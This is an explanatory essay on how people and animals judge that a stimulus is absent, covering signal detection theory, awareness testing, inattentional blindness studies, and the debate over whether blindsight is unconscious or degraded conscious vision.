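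The ideal viewer takes longer to say "absent" when more of the display is covered, while a viewer with a fixed rule answers sooner. On average, people's response times showed neither pattern. The experimenters then collected hundreds more trials from each of 20 people and found a reliable effect in eight of them, where about one would be expected by chance. With more of the display covered, four of the eight became slower and four became faster. Some people apparently allow for what they could have seen, while others largely take the evidence at face value, so the answer "absent" can come from different processes in different people.

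### Neurons that fire for "no"

If "no" is only a default, the brain should not need any special activity for it. Earlier recordings from monkeys were consistent with this. When an animal could plan its response as it decided, neurons changed their firing if it decided that a stimulus was present and stayed at their usual rate if it decided that there had been none. In *Active encoding of decisions about stimulus absence in primate prefrontal cortex neurons*, Merten and Nieder (2012) separated the decision from the movement and found neurons that actively encoded the decision that a stimulus was absent.

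Their two rhesus monkeys did much the same task as the crows, but answered by letting go of a lever or holding on to it instead of nodding or keeping still. A grey shape appeared for a tenth of a second on half the trials, often so faintly that the monkey missed it, and the coloured cue followed 2.7 seconds later. After one of the two colours, the monkey had to let go to answer "no", so it could not always give that answer by doing nothing.

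Of the 708 prefrontal neurons in Merten and Nieder's (2013) *Comparison of abstract decision encoding in the monkey prefrontal cortex*, 57 followed the "yes" decision just after the moment when a shape could appear. The sorting method labelled only one as a "no" neuron, and that label was an error. Towards the end of the delay, there were 104 "yes" neurons and 24 "no" neurons. Most of the "no" neurons fired more when the monkey decided that there had been no shape, whether it was right or had missed one. They stayed at their resting level when the monkey wrongly decided that there had been a shape, so their activity followed the monkey's decision and not what was on the screen.

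This counts against the simplest default account, in which "no" is just the lack of a "yes", because by the end of the delay the monkey's brain was in one active state for "present" and another for "absent". A more elaborate default account is still possible, in which a circuit waits for a signal and, if none arrives, switches on the "no" neurons so that the monkey can combine its answer with the colour. These neurons became active late, which fits that account as well as it fits a judgement that the stimulus was absent. Neither explanation requires the monkey to know how good its eyesight is.

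Barnett and Fleming (2026), in *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to look for a signal of absence in people. Participants reported whether they had seen a faint striped pattern in noise. From about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the stimulus, a computer program could predict from the recordings whether a person would report "absent" or "present", even after the researchers controlled for the pattern's strength. The program would also succeed if only "present" reports had their own brain activity, so this result does not prove that "absent" reports do.

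The experiment was mainly meant to compare seeing nothing with thinking of the number zero. People also did calculations with numerals and with sets of dots, some of them empty. The program found a pattern common to the numeral 0 and the empty set, but this pattern did not carry over to "absent" answers, except for a brief overlap with the empty set. Patterns for the colour of the stimuli did carry over between all the tasks, so the method could find common patterns where they existed. Deciding that one saw nothing therefore appears to be a different process from thinking of the number zero.

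### A listener with earplugs

An experimenter can test whether a subject knows how well he can hear by changing how well the subject hears and allowing a third answer, "I cannot tell". A correct "no" is not enough to show this, and neither is a neuron that fires for that answer.

Suppose a listener hears 95 of every 100 faint claps without earplugs but only 10 with them, and she never imagines a clap. The experimenter presents 100 claps and 100 silences in each condition.

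| | Ears open | Earplugs in |
|---|---|---|
| Claps she hears | 95 | 10 |
| Claps she misses | 5 | 90 |
| Silent trials | 100 | 100 |
| Trials on which she hears nothing | 105 | 190 |
| Share of those trials that really were silent | 95% | 53% |

Hearing nothing is an excellent reason for a listener to say "no" when her ears are open. When she is wearing earplugs, a "no" based on hearing nothing is hardly more likely to be right than a coin toss, so she should say "I cannot tell". The experimenter can encourage this by paying her one penny for a right answer, taking two pence for a wrong one, and doing neither when she says that she cannot tell. If she says "no" whenever she hears nothing, she gains an average of about 0.86 pence each time with open ears but loses about 0.42 pence each time with earplugs.

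Someone whose "no" is a default will say it on all 190 trials. So will someone who compares each impression with a fixed criterion, since the plugs only make the impressions weaker. The sound-level meter would also give "no" every time if a cushion covered its microphone. A listener who knows that she would have missed most of the claps will change her answer, although she still hears nothing on those trials.

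A sceptic could say that the listener has merely learned to say "I cannot tell" when she feels earplugs in her ears. The experimenter can check this with a second pair that feels identical but has a channel that lets sound through. Before the trials begin, the listener snaps her fingers beside her head. If she hears the snap clearly, she should go back to saying "no", but if she barely hears it, she should keep saying "I cannot tell". The snap doesn't indicate whether a clap will follow in any of the trials.

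The experimenter can also change the question. Suppose a listener wearing the real plugs has been saying "I cannot tell" about faint claps. On a silent trial, she should still say "no" when asked whether a door slammed beside her, because she would have heard that even through the plugs. If wearing the plugs simply triggered one fixed answer, she could not give both replies. As with the instruction to say "apple" for a clap, her first few answers matter most, because the payments have not yet trained her.

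A listener who keeps saying "no" with earplugs in may still be judging each impression, but without allowing for the plugs, as some people seem to have done with the covered letters. People can also lack the knowledge they would need to recognise that they cannot tell. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) discusses patients with neglect, who fail to notice their own visual deficits, and cites a suggestion that they no longer form the expectations about normal vision that would make the gap apparent. Such a patient could sincerely say "no" about an object on the side he neglects, without realising that "I cannot tell" would be a better answer.

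## Separating sensitivity from guessing and bias

If claps are faint enough, any listener misses some of them, and she sometimes mistakes a creak in the floor for a clap. To know how well she hears, a reader needs the number of right and wrong answers she gave after claps and after silences. Gurney left out these counts.

Each trial has one of four outcomes:

| | Listener says "yes" | Listener says "no" |
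|---|---|---|
| Clap | Hit | Miss |
| Silence | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of claps after which a listener says "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of silent catch trials after which she says "yes". The hit rate means very little without the false-alarm rate. A listener who says "yes" after 80 of 100 claps may have good hearing, or she may say "yes" four times out of five whether or not there was a clap. If she also says "yes" after 80 of 100 silences, her answers do not depend on the claps.

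### Noisy evidence and a criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, uses these two rates to calculate how well a person tells claps from silence and, separately, how readily she says "yes". It builds on an 1860 proposal by Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, that the same stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time because of random variation in the nervous system.

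According to the theory, claps produce stronger impressions than silences on average, but both vary, and some silences produce stronger impressions than some claps. The listener will therefore make some mistakes wherever she sets her criterion. A strict criterion gives her few false alarms but many misses, and a lenient one does the opposite.

In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from silence form a bell curve, and those from claps form another of the same width. Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The criterion measure, c, is the distance from the point halfway between the peaks to the listener's criterion. It is positive if she leans towards "no" and negative if she leans towards "yes". The formulas are:

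- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the area under the curve lies to the left of its peak, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation past the peak, so z(0.84) is about 1. The curve is symmetric, so z(0.16) is about −1.

The first formula follows from the two curves. The false-alarm rate is the share of the silence curve above the criterion, so the criterion is −z(false-alarm rate) above the silence peak. By the same reasoning, the clap peak is z(hit rate) above the criterion. Adding the two distances gives the distance between the peaks.

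### Three listeners

Suppose that Ruth, Joan and Peter each hear the question 200 times, after 100 claps and 100 silences.

| | Hits | False alarms | Answers correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | 10 | 85% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Joan | 50 | 2 | 74% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Peter | 100 | 100 | 50% | none measurable | none measurable |

For Ruth, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. For Joan, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so her d′ is 2.05 and her c is 1.03.

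Joan says "no" to half the claps and gets far fewer answers right than Ruth, yet she hears nearly as well. She wants to be surer before she says "yes". The theory predicts that she would score about 78 hits if she relaxed her criterion until she made ten false alarms, as Ruth does.

Peter always says "yes", so his hit and false-alarm rates are both 1, and the formulas fail because z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, which makes both rates 100.5/101 and his d′ zero. Peter may have excellent hearing, but his answers can't show it because they are the same whether or not the stimulus is present.

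A short perfect record proves little. With the same correction, a subject who is right about three claps and three silences gets a d′ of 2.3, which is hardly more than Ruth's, though she made 30 mistakes.

A high d′ shows that the subject's answers track the claps, but not which cue the subject is using. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, discuss an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Someone has to say whether a briefly flashed shape was a square or a diamond. She notices that squares cause a flicker at one spot on the screen, and answers correctly without seeing a shape. Similarly, one of Gurney's subjects could have reached a d′ of 2 by listening for the rustle of a sleeve.

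### Choosing between two intervals

Two-interval forced choice largely removes the need for a criterion, because the listener can choose whichever period gave the stronger impression. On average, the impression from the clap is stronger by d′. Since both impressions vary, the difference between them varies more than either one, with a standard deviation of √2. The share of correct choices is therefore the part of a standard bell curve that lies below d′/√2. For Ruth this is 2.12/1.41, or 1.50, which gives about 93% correct. Joan should also score about 93%, because her strictness no longer lowers her score.

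A preference for one interval can still bias the results. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* notes that a d′ of 1 gives about 76% correct only if the listener has no such preference. Someone who tends to choose the first interval will seem more sensitive than they are when the clap comes first and less sensitive when it comes second. An experimenter can correct for this by putting the clap in each interval equally often and calculating d′ from both kinds of trial.

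Forced choice also has a drawback for Gurney's argument, which requires the subject to assert something, as she does in yes/no detection. In forced choice, the listener never has to say that she heard a clap or that there was none. She may pick the right interval while insisting that she is guessing, as people with blindsight do when they point to lights they say they cannot see.

### How many trials are enough

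A subject who guesses has a 1 in 64 chance of being right six times out of six. If a coin toss decides whether there is a clap each time, the same is true of someone who always says "yes", because he has an even chance of being right on each toss. If ten people guess, the chance that at least one of them gets all six right is about 15%, so a report that mentions only the successes could easily make lucky guessing look like awareness.

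More trials also make d′ more precise. With 100 claps and 100 silences, the 95% confidence interval for Ruth's d′ runs from about 1.7 to 2.6, so nobody could tell from these results whether she or Joan hears better. With ten of each and the same rates, the interval would run from roughly 0.7 to 3.5.

Short tests are an even bigger problem when a researcher wants to show that people are unaware of something. Suppose a listener can hear just enough to be right 60% of the time. In a test of 20 trials, she needs 15 right answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level, and she will get that many only about 13% of the time. When she doesn't, a careless researcher would probably report that she heard nothing. In a test of 200 trials, she needs 113 right answers and will get them about 86% of the time.

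Psychologists have made this mistake on a large scale. In a contextual cuing experiment, people search for a target among other items and get faster when an arrangement repeats, although they often seem unable to recognise it. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 such studies containing 181 statistical analyses of awareness tests. According to *Regressive research*, the average power of these tests was about 0.2, so they would miss real awareness about four times in five. The reviewers pooled 67 experiments that had each found no significant awareness and obtained a small but clear effect (0.16 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.22).

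A better statistical test can recover some of the lost power. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026) point out in *Increasing power for detecting awareness* that the usual tests estimate from the data how much people's scores vary, but if everyone is guessing, the number of trials already determines this. Suppose 20 people answer 100 questions each and average 53% correct. One person could easily score 53 by guessing, but the group's average is 2.7 standard errors above chance, and guessing would produce an average that high less than once in 200 attempts.

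A group average can also hide awareness. Someone who hears the sound but mixes up the buttons will score as far below 50% as they would otherwise have scored above it, and their score will cancel out that of someone who used the right buttons. Lublinsky and colleagues therefore add a second test that detects departures from chance in either direction. They applied their methods and three common ones to 79 results from 15 studies of unconscious processing. All the methods agreed on 61 of the results. In six others, only the new methods detected above-chance scores, but they also missed three effects that two of the older methods detected.

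### What a "no" can mean

Joan says "no" after half of the claps. On those trials, she may have heard nothing, or she may have heard something faint but not been sure enough to call it a clap. This is the criterion problem, and d′ alone does not solve it. Her d′ shows that she could have said "yes" to more of the claps if she had accepted more false alarms, but not what those claps were like for her.

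The philosopher Matthias Michel, in *The old and new criterion problems*, gives two good reasons to expect people to be too strict. People tend to use a single criterion for faint and strong stimuli, and a criterion that suits the average stimulus is too strict for the faintest. They also often try to keep false alarms below some fixed level. Suppose a listener tolerates false alarms on 5% of silent trials. If her d′ is 2, she will report about 64% of the claps. If the claps become fainter and her d′ drops to 1, she will report only about 26%, and her c will rise from 0.64 to 1.14. Studies of awareness usually use very faint or brief stimuli, so their participants are especially likely to say "no" to things they have partly perceived.

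Michel thinks researchers can deal with this problem in two ways. One is to ask people to judge some feature of the stimulus and then say how confident they are, or whether they saw it. The researcher then measures their insight into which of their judgements are right, in a way that does not depend on how cautious they are. If someone judges well but has no such insight, Michel infers that she was using unconscious information. This assumes that people's reports about their own minds draw mainly on conscious information.

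The other way is to have people compare two intervals. In an experiment by Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau, people saw two brief striped patterns, judged which way each one tilted, and bet on the judgement they trusted more. The experimenters sometimes left out one of the patterns without telling them. If people can judge the tilt correctly but bet on a real pattern no more often than on a blank, seeing the pattern seems to have been no different for them from seeing nothing. Caution should not affect this result, because it gives no reason to prefer either interval. Michel grants that neither method would detect an experience that people cannot report at all.

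### A changed experience or a changed answer

Michel's "new criterion problem" arises when something shifts a person's answers. Suppose a hypnotist tells a subject to expect a lot of claps, and the subject then says "yes" more often after both claps and silences, so that his d′ stays the same and his c falls. He may only have become more willing to agree, or the suggestion may have made him hear claps in the silence.

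A change in c can reflect a change in how things look, not just in how people answer, even though d′ is treated as the measure of perception. Michel shows this with a visual illusion. A participant sorts lines into short (5 cm) and long (7 cm), and says "long" when a line looks longer than 6 cm. The experimenter then adds fins to the ends that make every line look shorter. The participant now says "short" more often but tells the two lengths apart as well as before, so c changes and d′ stays the same. A preference for the word "short" would have the same effect on both measures.

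One way to tell the two apart is to have people reproduce what they saw. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026), in *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, tried this with 505 people in three experiments. On each trial, a dim striped patch either appeared for 25 milliseconds or did not appear. In the first two experiments, people then learned whether to answer "present" or "absent", or instead to use a mouse wheel to give a new patch the contrast they had just seen. The experimenters tried to raise the number of "present" answers in three ways. Some people saw a small dot just before the patch that drew their attention to its location. Others were shown a patch on 90% of trials. A third group lost five points for each miss but only one for each false alarm.

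All three methods led people to answer "present" more often, even when there was no patch. Only the dot consistently raised the contrast people set when they reproduced a patch. Frequent patches and penalties for misses mainly made people less likely to leave the contrast at zero, which is much like saying "absent" less often.

The third experiment dropped the present/absent question and asked people only to reproduce what they saw. This time, showing patches frequently did not affect how often people left the contrast at zero, but the dot had the same effects as before. This is good evidence that the dot changed how the patches looked, and that frequent patches had changed only people's decisions. The experimenters could not repeat the test with penalties for misses, because a miss is possible only when someone has to say "present" or "absent". The method also needs a stimulus with an adjustable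 quality, such as contrast. A version for Gurney's claps might let the subject turn a knob until a recorded clap was as loud as the one he had heard, or leave it at zero if he had heard nothing.

Confidence ratings may be a less reliable guide. Michel describes experiments in which confidence shifted when people's perception of motion changed but not when they followed an instruction about how to answer if unsure. But Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues report that in their earlier work, confidence also shifted with changes that affected only people's decisions.

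### Brain signals sorted by answer

Many researchers study unconscious processing by recording brain activity and sorting the trials by the participant's answer. If the brain responds to stimuli that the participant called "unseen", they conclude that it processed those stimuli unconsciously. Fahrenfort and colleagues, in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, show that the result depends on how strict the participant was about answering "seen".

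A stricter criterion moves the weakest of the "seen" stimuli into the "unseen" group. These are weaker than the other "seen" stimuli but stronger than all the "unseen" ones, so the average of both groups goes up. Suppose that the signals from a stimulus average 2, with a standard deviation of 1. With a criterion of 1, the "unseen" signals average about 0.5 and the "seen" ones 2.3. With a criterion of 3, the averages are 1.7 and 3.5. The average "unconscious" signal is now more than three times as strong, although the brain's response to the stimulus hasn't changed.

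Fahrenfort and colleagues tested this with recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. People watched a rapid series of line patterns, one of which contained a square on some trials. They heard an unpleasant tone and lost a little money for missing a square in the lenient blocks, and for reporting one that was not there in the strict blocks. In the first experiment, with 16 people, c rose from −0.30 in the lenient blocks to 0.73 in the strict ones, while d′ changed only from 2.12 to 2.39. A computer program then used the recordings to tell trials with a square from trials without one. When the experimenters sorted the trials by answer, the program did better in the strict blocks than in the lenient ones. There was no reliable difference when they left the trials unsorted, so the sorting had produced the effect.

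A second experiment, with 26 people, used the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from 0 for no experience to 3 for a clear one. The penalties shifted c on this scale too, from −0.59 to 0.60, although its supporters hope that people will choose 0 only when they have seen nothing. The distortion appeared mainly in the "seen" trials, whereas in the first experiment it had appeared in the "unseen" ones. Simulations suggest that the difference arose because the second task was harder, so researchers cannot easily predict which trials will be affected.

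Kristian Sandberg and Morten Overgaard, two researchers who work with the scale, objected to the penalties and to an instruction to press 0 only if completely convinced that no square had appeared. The objection is fair because being sure there was no square is different from having no experience of one. The second experiment therefore shows that the scale can fail under these conditions, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. The objection does not apply to the first experiment, which used a plain yes/no task.

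### People who say they noticed nothing

In one experiment, people counted basketball passes in a film, and about half failed to notice a woman in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and many take it as evidence that people are not aware of what they do not attend to. The evidence is usually a "no" to a question such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" Researchers rarely asked this of people who had been shown nothing unusual, so they had no false-alarm rate and could not tell how strict people were about answering "yes".

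Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) added these catch trials in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. Each person could have only one critical trial, because the stimulus would no longer be unexpected the second time. The researchers therefore recruited more than 25,000 people online for five experiments and analysed each group's answers as if they came from a single person.

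In the first experiment, 374 people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 107 people (29%) said no. The experimenters then told them that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those 107, 64% chose the correct side (d′ = 0.51), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

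Three of the later experiments included people who were shown no extra object. In two of these experiments, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the sides of a box. The extra object, when present, was a shape that crossed the display for five seconds.

| Extra object | People analysed | "Yes" when it appeared | "Yes" when it did not | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue line, shown briefly | 1,261 | 72% | 11% | 1.81 | 0.31 |
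| Black or white moving shape | 1,278 | 43% | 6% | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| Orange or green moving shape | 10,830 | 71% | 7% | 2.01 | 0.45 |

The 11% is calculated from the published d′ and c. In all three experiments c was clearly above zero, so people leaned towards "no". The calculation assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, but this assumption has little effect. In the largest experiment, c stays at about 0.44 even if one curve is a quarter wider or narrower than the other.

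People who said "no" could still tell something about the moving shapes. In the largest experiment, their d′ was 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for shape, both small but reliably above zero, but they could not tell which side the object had been on. With the black and white shapes, d′ for colour was much higher, at 0.82, but some of this may have come from reasoning. Someone counting white squares might think she would have noticed another white object, and guess that the one she missed was black. She could not have made this inference with the orange and green shapes.

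The remaining experiment, with 5,296 people, used the red line again, and the experimenters asked how confident people were in their "no". The 204 who were most confident still did better than chance at choosing which side the line was on (d′ = 0.34), but the 601 at the next level of confidence did not (d′ = 0.05). In the two groups combined, 51% chose the correct side, which is no better than guessing. The evidence that people know something about the line is therefore much stronger for those who had doubts about their "no".

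A journal reviewer called the conclusion of Nartker and colleagues "modest but important", and tied it to poor methods for collecting reports after the event. The wording of the question is one weakness, because someone who saw a red line might not have thought it unusual or worth mentioning. Such people contribute to a positive c, as do those who were unsure whether they had seen anything.

The group results also can't show which people saw the line, or how clearly. In the first experiment, 64% correct is what one would expect if about 29 of the 107 people knew which side the line was on and the other 78 guessed, or if all 107 had a faint impression of it. Nartker and colleagues favour the view that inattention weakens awareness without abolishing it. They accept that the correct answers could instead come from unconscious processing, as in the usual account of blindsight. But they argue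 that when a healthy person deliberately reports a feature of an object, researchers should presume she was conscious of it unless they have a strong reason not to.

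## Correct guesses by people who report seeing nothing

Some people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly about lights and shapes an experimenter shows them there. Psychologists call this blindsight. The damage is to the primary visual cortex, or V1, an area at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Each side of the brain processes the opposite half of the visual field, so someone who loses V1 on the left reports seeing nothing to the right.

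A healthy person who denies noticing a shape and then correctly guesses its position may have seen it faintly and been unsure. Most researchers think that people with blindsight guess correctly without any awareness. If so, accurate answers about a stimulus do not show that the person was conscious of it.

### Patients DB and GY

*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes some of the first experiments with a patient known as DB, by the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, who introduced the term "blindsight". Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed a light in DB's blind field and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly. He was much more accurate when he reached for it with a finger, especially with larger lights. He could also guess well above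 chance whether a shape was an X or an O, and whether a line was horizontal or vertical.

The most studied patient is GY, who lost almost all of his left V1 in a traffic accident at age eight. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), recounts that GY used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. In a standard eye test, GY reported seeing almost nothing to the right of centre. Yet in some experiments he was almost always correct about which way a target in his blind field had moved.

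### The same light with two different questions

In an eye test, patients say whether they see a light, while in a blindsight experiment they often say which of two intervals contained it. A strict criterion could make the two answers look contradictory, even in someone with healthy eyes. Suppose a cautious woman watches for a dim light, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 2. She will say "yes" to only 16% of the lights and to about one blank in 740. If she has to choose between two intervals, she will still be right 92% of the time.

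To rule this out, Azzopardi and Cowey (*Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, 1997) gave GY both tasks with the same stimulus and compared his sensitivity in each, rather than his percentage of correct answers. They estimated his yes/no sensitivity at several levels of strictness about saying yes, which avoided assuming that the bell curves for light and no light were equally wide. If both kinds of answer draw on the same information, the two sensitivities should agree once the forced-choice figure is divided by √2 to correct for the advantage of comparing two intervals.

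The two measures of sensitivity agreed for people with normal vision and for GY's good field. In his blind field, however, GY was significantly more sensitive when he chose which interval contained a light than when he said whether there had been one. His caution about saying yes could not explain the difference.

Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), then found that the gap appeared with static targets but not with moving ones. GY was also extremely cautious when he answered "yes" or "no". His c was about 2 in that task, but about 0 both when he chose between intervals and when they told him to say "yes" if he saw a target and otherwise to guess whether there had been one. A strict criterion was therefore enough to explain why he denied seeing moving targets that he could detect, but it was only part of the explanation for static ones.

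These results come from one patient, and the √2 rule does not always hold even for people with normal vision. Phillips cites a review that found little reason to rely on it. But a general failure of the rule would not explain why it held for the control subjects and for GY's other targets.

### Monkeys that could answer "no light"

In an experiment published in *Nature* in 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested whether monkeys without V1 on one side have the same kind of vision as GY. In the first part, the monkeys had to touch the place where a light had appeared, and they could do this even in the affected half of the visual field. In the second part, some trials had no light, and pressing a large outlined square on those trials earned a reward. When a light appeared in the affected half, the monkeys almost always pressed the square.

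Cowey and Stoerig's follow-up, *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), reports the same result with three monkeys. All three treated a light in the affected field as a blank trial, though it was bright enough for them to detect. In another test, two lights sometimes appeared together, one on each side. Two of the monkeys consistently responded as if only the light outside the affected field had appeared.

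The monkey presses the square to report that a screen is blank, and gives a different response to lights in its good field. Its response to a light in the affected field therefore indicates whether that light seems to the monkey more like a light in the good field or more like a blank screen. This is a yes/no question in the same sense as the crows' task. One weakness is that a monkey might press the square even if it had a faint, strange impression unlike an ordinary light.

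In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) found other problems with the 1995 experiment. The square was on the screen only in the second part, so the monkeys might have pressed it because it was conspicuous. The two parts took place months apart and offered different numbers of positions. Cowey and Stoerig also did not measure the monkeys' bias or check whether a very faint light in the good field would produce the same pattern.

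Yoshida and Isa corrected these faults in an experiment with two macaques whose left V1 they had removed. In the forced-choice task, a target always appeared in one of two positions, and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes/no task, the same target appeared on only 30% of trials, and on the others the monkey had to keep its eyes still for 0.7 seconds. Both tasks took place in the same session.

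A monkey that locates the target on some forced-choice trials and guesses on the rest will get half of its guesses right. If it is right on 94% of trials, it has probably located the target on 88% and guessed correctly on another 6%. Yoshida and Isa used this reasoning to predict how often each monkey should look at the target in the yes/no task.

| Target | Monkey | Correct in forced choice | Predicted in yes/no | Observed in yes/no |
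|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected field | T | 94% | 88% | 51% |
| Affected field | A | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| Good field, very faint | T | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| Good field, very faint | A | 91% | 82% | 84% |

The monkeys missed far more targets than predicted in the affected field, but not in the good field, even when the targets there were very faint. Weak vision alone therefore does not produce the extra misses.

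To deal with bias, Yoshida and Isa varied how often the target appeared, which made the monkeys more or less willing to move their eyes, and measured sensitivity across the whole range. For targets in the affected field, sensitivity was still clearly lower in the yes/no task, though above zero. There was no such difference for faint targets in the good field. When the target appeared on half the trials, both monkeys were biased towards "yes" in the affected field, although the bias was statistically reliable in only one. GY had been biased towards "no". Yoshida and Isa suggest that he was reporting what he experienced, while the monkeys were simply trying to earn juice.

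### Phillips's case for degraded vision

Phillips thinks people with blindsight consciously see the things they guess about. On his view, their vision is so poor and so unlike ordinary vision that they hesitate to call it seeing. They have one conscious signal, which is good enough for a forced choice but rarely strong enough to pass their criterion for "yes".

One of Phillips's best pieces of evidence is an experiment in which Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright white patch at different places in GY's visual field. When they told him to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it for patches in the blind field. But when they told him to press it if he was aware of something, he pressed it for patches across large parts of that field. Phillips concludes that the word "aware" had lowered GY's criterion. In another experiment, GY knew where a black circle would flash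 and had to say which of two intervals contained it. At one location he was right on 98% of trials and reported awareness on 65%, and at another he was right on 97% and reported awareness on 62%. He said he was "seeing a lot".

Phillips still has to explain why GY was less sensitive to static targets in the yes/no task. He adopts Azzopardi and Cowey's 2001 suggestion that GY's criterion was unsteady. If a person's criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, the effect on his answers is the same as adding that much noise to his impressions. Their standard deviation seems to rise from 1 to √2, so a true d′ of 2 looks like 2/√2, or about 1.41. His forced-choice score does not depend on a criterion, so it is unaffected. Azzopardi and Cowey found some support for an unsteady criterion in the way GY's answers depended on his earlier ones. The same explanation could apply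 to Yoshida and Isa's monkeys, because the study's method corrects for a criterion that is too strict or too lenient, but not for a changing one.

### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), accept that patients are aware of some stimuli in the blind field, especially fast, high-contrast ones. They defend blindsight mainly for static or slow targets with low contrast. They also point out that awareness of something is not enough for Phillips's argument. A patient who senses only that something happened, perhaps because his eyes moved, cannot use that feeling to tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. When Stoerig and Barth looked for a static stimulus in GY's good field that matched his experience in the blind field, he said that nothing visible there matched it at all.

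Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment that compared GY's good and blind visual fields. Navindra Persaud and colleagues showed him weaker stimuli in the good field so that he was equally accurate in both. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind field. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers in both fields, so he was not more cautious in the blind one. But his bets in the blind field were less closely related to whether his answers were right.

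Phillips replies that people can do a task equally well in different ways. Someone who is colour-blind can tell from the lamp's position that a traffic light means stop, and will be right as often as someone who sees red. Similarly, GY may have had a different kind of experience in each field and used a stricter criterion for the less familiar kind. Michel and Lau object that this doesn't explain why his caution affected what he said about awareness but not how he bet. They add that people with normal vision find it hard to keep separate criteria for different places. Phillips can explain the 43% and the 3%, but only by supposing that GY had experiences he did not acknowledge even when he was confident enough to bet.

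Another experiment raises doubt about whether GY's guesses were judgements. Persaud and Cowey showed him a striped patch in the upper or lower part of one visual field and asked him where it was not. Someone who can judge where the patch is should be able to do this at once. In his good field, GY did better as the contrast rose. In his blind field, with a high-contrast patch, he wrongly chose the patch's location on 62% of trials, almost as often as he chose it when asked where the patch was (64%). He seems to have been drawn to the patch whichever question he was answering.

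Phillips suggests that GY followed a sensible rule. He chose the side with the stronger impression unless he saw the patch, in which case he chose the other side. With a very strict criterion for "seeing", he would hardly ever have switched. This would produce the observed errors, but it implies that GY never thought of choosing the side with the weaker impression. An experimenter could test the explanation by telling him to do that.

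### A threshold for experience

Both sides use signal detection theory, but they disagree about what the criterion separates. Phillips thinks it is the point at which the patient decides to say "yes", with conscious impressions on both sides of it. Michel and Lau think there may be a second, perceptual criterion, below which sensory activity produces no experience at all. They argue that neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when there is no elephant, and nobody has a faint experience of an elephant each time.

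They suggest that in blindsight the damage weakens the signals but the perceptual criterion does not adjust, so most signals fall below it. An experimenter can persuade a patient to say "yes" more often without changing what he experiences. When the signals fall below the perceptual criterion, the patient has no experience to guide his answers, which could be why his criterion for saying "yes" is unsteady for static targets. He sometimes sees moving targets, so he has a better guide for those.

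Phillips objects that a theory with one conscious signal and one criterion is simpler. Michel and Lau answer that other evidence already points to perceptual criteria. In one experiment, researchers unpredictably altered the activity of V1 neurons in mice on some presentations. This changed how readily the mice responded but had little effect on their sensitivity. The mice could hardly have deliberately adjusted their strategy to match these unpredictable alterations.

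The mouse experiment shows that a change in the criterion measure can start in the visual system. It does not show whether a mouse experiences anything when a signal falls below the criterion, which is the question about GY. Hits and false alarms cannot answer that question, as the example of the finned lines showed. Signal detection theory is therefore compatible with genuine blindsight but does not establish that anyone has it.

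### Observers without brain damage

Experimenters found correct guesses without reported awareness long before anyone studied blindsight. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves with two slightly different pressures on a finger. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, report that even when Peirce and Jastrow felt no difference, they chose the stronger pressure well above chance. In 1898 Boris Sidis showed people letters and digits from so far away that they saw only a blur, but they still guessed the characters better than chance.

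Neither experiment rules out a weak conscious impression. In a more recent version from 2006, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham briefly showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a second figure that made it harder to see. People named the shape equally well whether the second figure came 33 or 104 milliseconds after the first, but they reported seeing the shape about 10% less often with the shorter delay. Phillips points to later work showing that the two figures merge into one at the shorter delay. People can work out the shape from the merged figure while doubting that they saw the shape itself.

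Tarryn Balsdon and Paul Azzopardi repeated the experiment in 2015. The difference disappeared when they measured performance with a bias-free forced-choice task, or when they varied the criterion for reporting awareness. They also found no general gap between performance and awareness when they removed bias from both measures.

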